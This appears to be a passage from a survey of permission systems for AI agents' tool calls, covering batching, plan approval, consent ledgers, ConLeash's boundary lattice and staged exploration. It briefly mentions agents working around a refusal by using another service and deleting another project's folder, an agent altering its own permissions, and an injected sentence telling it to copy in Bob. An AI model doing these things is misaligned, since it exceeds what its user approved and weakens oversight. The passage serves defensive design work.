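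The simplest way to reduce interruptions is to ask several questions at once. *Metis* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, settles every pending question in a batch before any of the permitted calls starts. Suppose the assistant wants to share the draft with the reviewing agent and then send the report to Alice. The manager can refuse the second step before the assistant shares the draft. This only works for calls the agent can already list, so it can't cover a step that depends on what the reviewer finds.

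Some products have the user approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, but most prompts in real products show only a one-line raw command. A plan also lets the manager reject an approach once. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish rejecting an approach from rejecting a single action. Otherwise, if she refuses an upload to one analysis service, the assistant may ask to use another.

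A grouped permission is still explicit if the manager can see which operations, resources and recipients it covers, and if the system stores those limits. If she approves "prepare and share the report" and a model later infers that this includes writing to Bob, she has not granted that permission.

Grouping can also help with actions that are harmless alone but not together, such as reading the complaints file and then writing to Alice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which tracks where information came from and shows what the pending action would do when combined with earlier ones. In a user study, people with the ledger made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster than people given the same evidence in an ordinary log, although the sample was too small to be confident about the difference in approvals.

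Explicit permissions can require few prompts. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), designs that tie each approval to a specific effect completed all 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. However, the study simulated both the approvers and their fatigue. The paper's more useful conclusion is that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern what matters.

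### Asking only when a call crosses a boundary

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, have a more systematic way to decide which prompts should remain. Their system, ConLeash, sits between the agent and its tools and describes each call with four properties:

φ = ⟨input location, output location, sensitivity, effects⟩

Suppose the assistant tries to read `/report/prices.txt`. The input is one file, the output goes to the assistant's own context, the data isn't sensitive, and the only effect is reading. ConLeash offers the manager several limits for the permission, such as this file or the whole folder, and she chooses "always allow" for the folder.

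The possible boundaries form a lattice, a structure in which some boundaries contain others. A single file is within its folder, for example, and permission to read is within permission to read and write. A new call φ fits an approved boundary φ′ only if it fits on all four properties:

φ ⊑ φ′ if lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊆ τ′ and E ⊆ E′

Here, lᵢ and lₒ are the input and output locations, τ is the sensitivity and E is the set of effects. Later calls would then go like this:

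| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read `/report/sales.txt` | Runs | It is in the approved folder |
| Read `/payroll/salaries.txt` | Asks | It is outside the folder |
| Delete `/report/prices.txt` | Asks | Permission to read doesn't include deleting |
| Email a sensitive file to an outside address | Blocked, if the manager has forbidden it | A prohibition overrides every permission |

ConLeash also tracks sensitive data, so if the assistant compresses a sensitive file, the system treats the archive as sensitive too. If the closest matching rules for a call conflict, ConLeash prompts the user to decide.

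The four properties alone are too coarse for the partner report. Alice and Bob are both outside addresses, so approving a message to Alice could also cover one to Bob. ConLeash boundaries can therefore also specify particular files and recipients.

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, which a language model generated and the researchers reviewed. ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls run without a prompt and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have triggered a prompt or a block. In a replay of 50 real sessions from six developers, it caught 278 of 291 boundary crossings, while the usual "always allow" setting for a tool caught none.

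The second comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled boundary crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. It still shows how much a permission for a whole tool leaves unchecked. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another.

In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, which applies that permission only within a set boundary, compared with 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under boundaries that participants had already approved, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. These results are encouraging because people seem more willing to give permission in advance when it has clear limits. But a call that crosses a boundary usually triggers another prompt, and only 3 of the 16 had said they read consent prompts carefully.

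These permissions are explicit because the user chooses the boundary and the system records it. They would stop being explicit if the system opened the folder by itself after the manager approved two files. ConLeash can also let through a call that the manager never approved, because a language model assigns the call's four properties. Although the comparison that follows is exact, it relies on those properties being right.

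ConLeash's rules also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". "Always allow" therefore creates a standing permission unless other software removes it when the task ends.

### Letting the agent look around first

None of this helps much if the manager doesn't know what to approve. She can instead grant access in stages, which follows Zhou and Zhang's suggestion of limited exploration. She might first let the assistant see the names and dates of the customer files for an hour, without opening the files or sending anything out. The assistant could then make one request that lists the 40 records it needs and the recipient.

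*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, divides actions similarly. Its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. They have to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an agent that changed its own configuration could alter its permissions. They always need approval to submit a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

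Both stages are explicit if the first has a recorded limit and the agent needs approval to go beyond it. The same is true of the elastic scheme from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. When an agent uses up its budget for extra authority, it sends the owner one combined request instead of a series of prompts. As in Silverlock's model, the system can suggest a lasting change to the agent's permissions, but the owner has to approve it.

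The assistant's read access has to be narrow during exploration. If it can open every customer record, it can see the data that the later approval was supposed to protect. It may also read the sentence asking it to copy in Bob, which could influence its request. The approval form should therefore take the records and recipients from the proposed grant, not from the assistant's summary of it.
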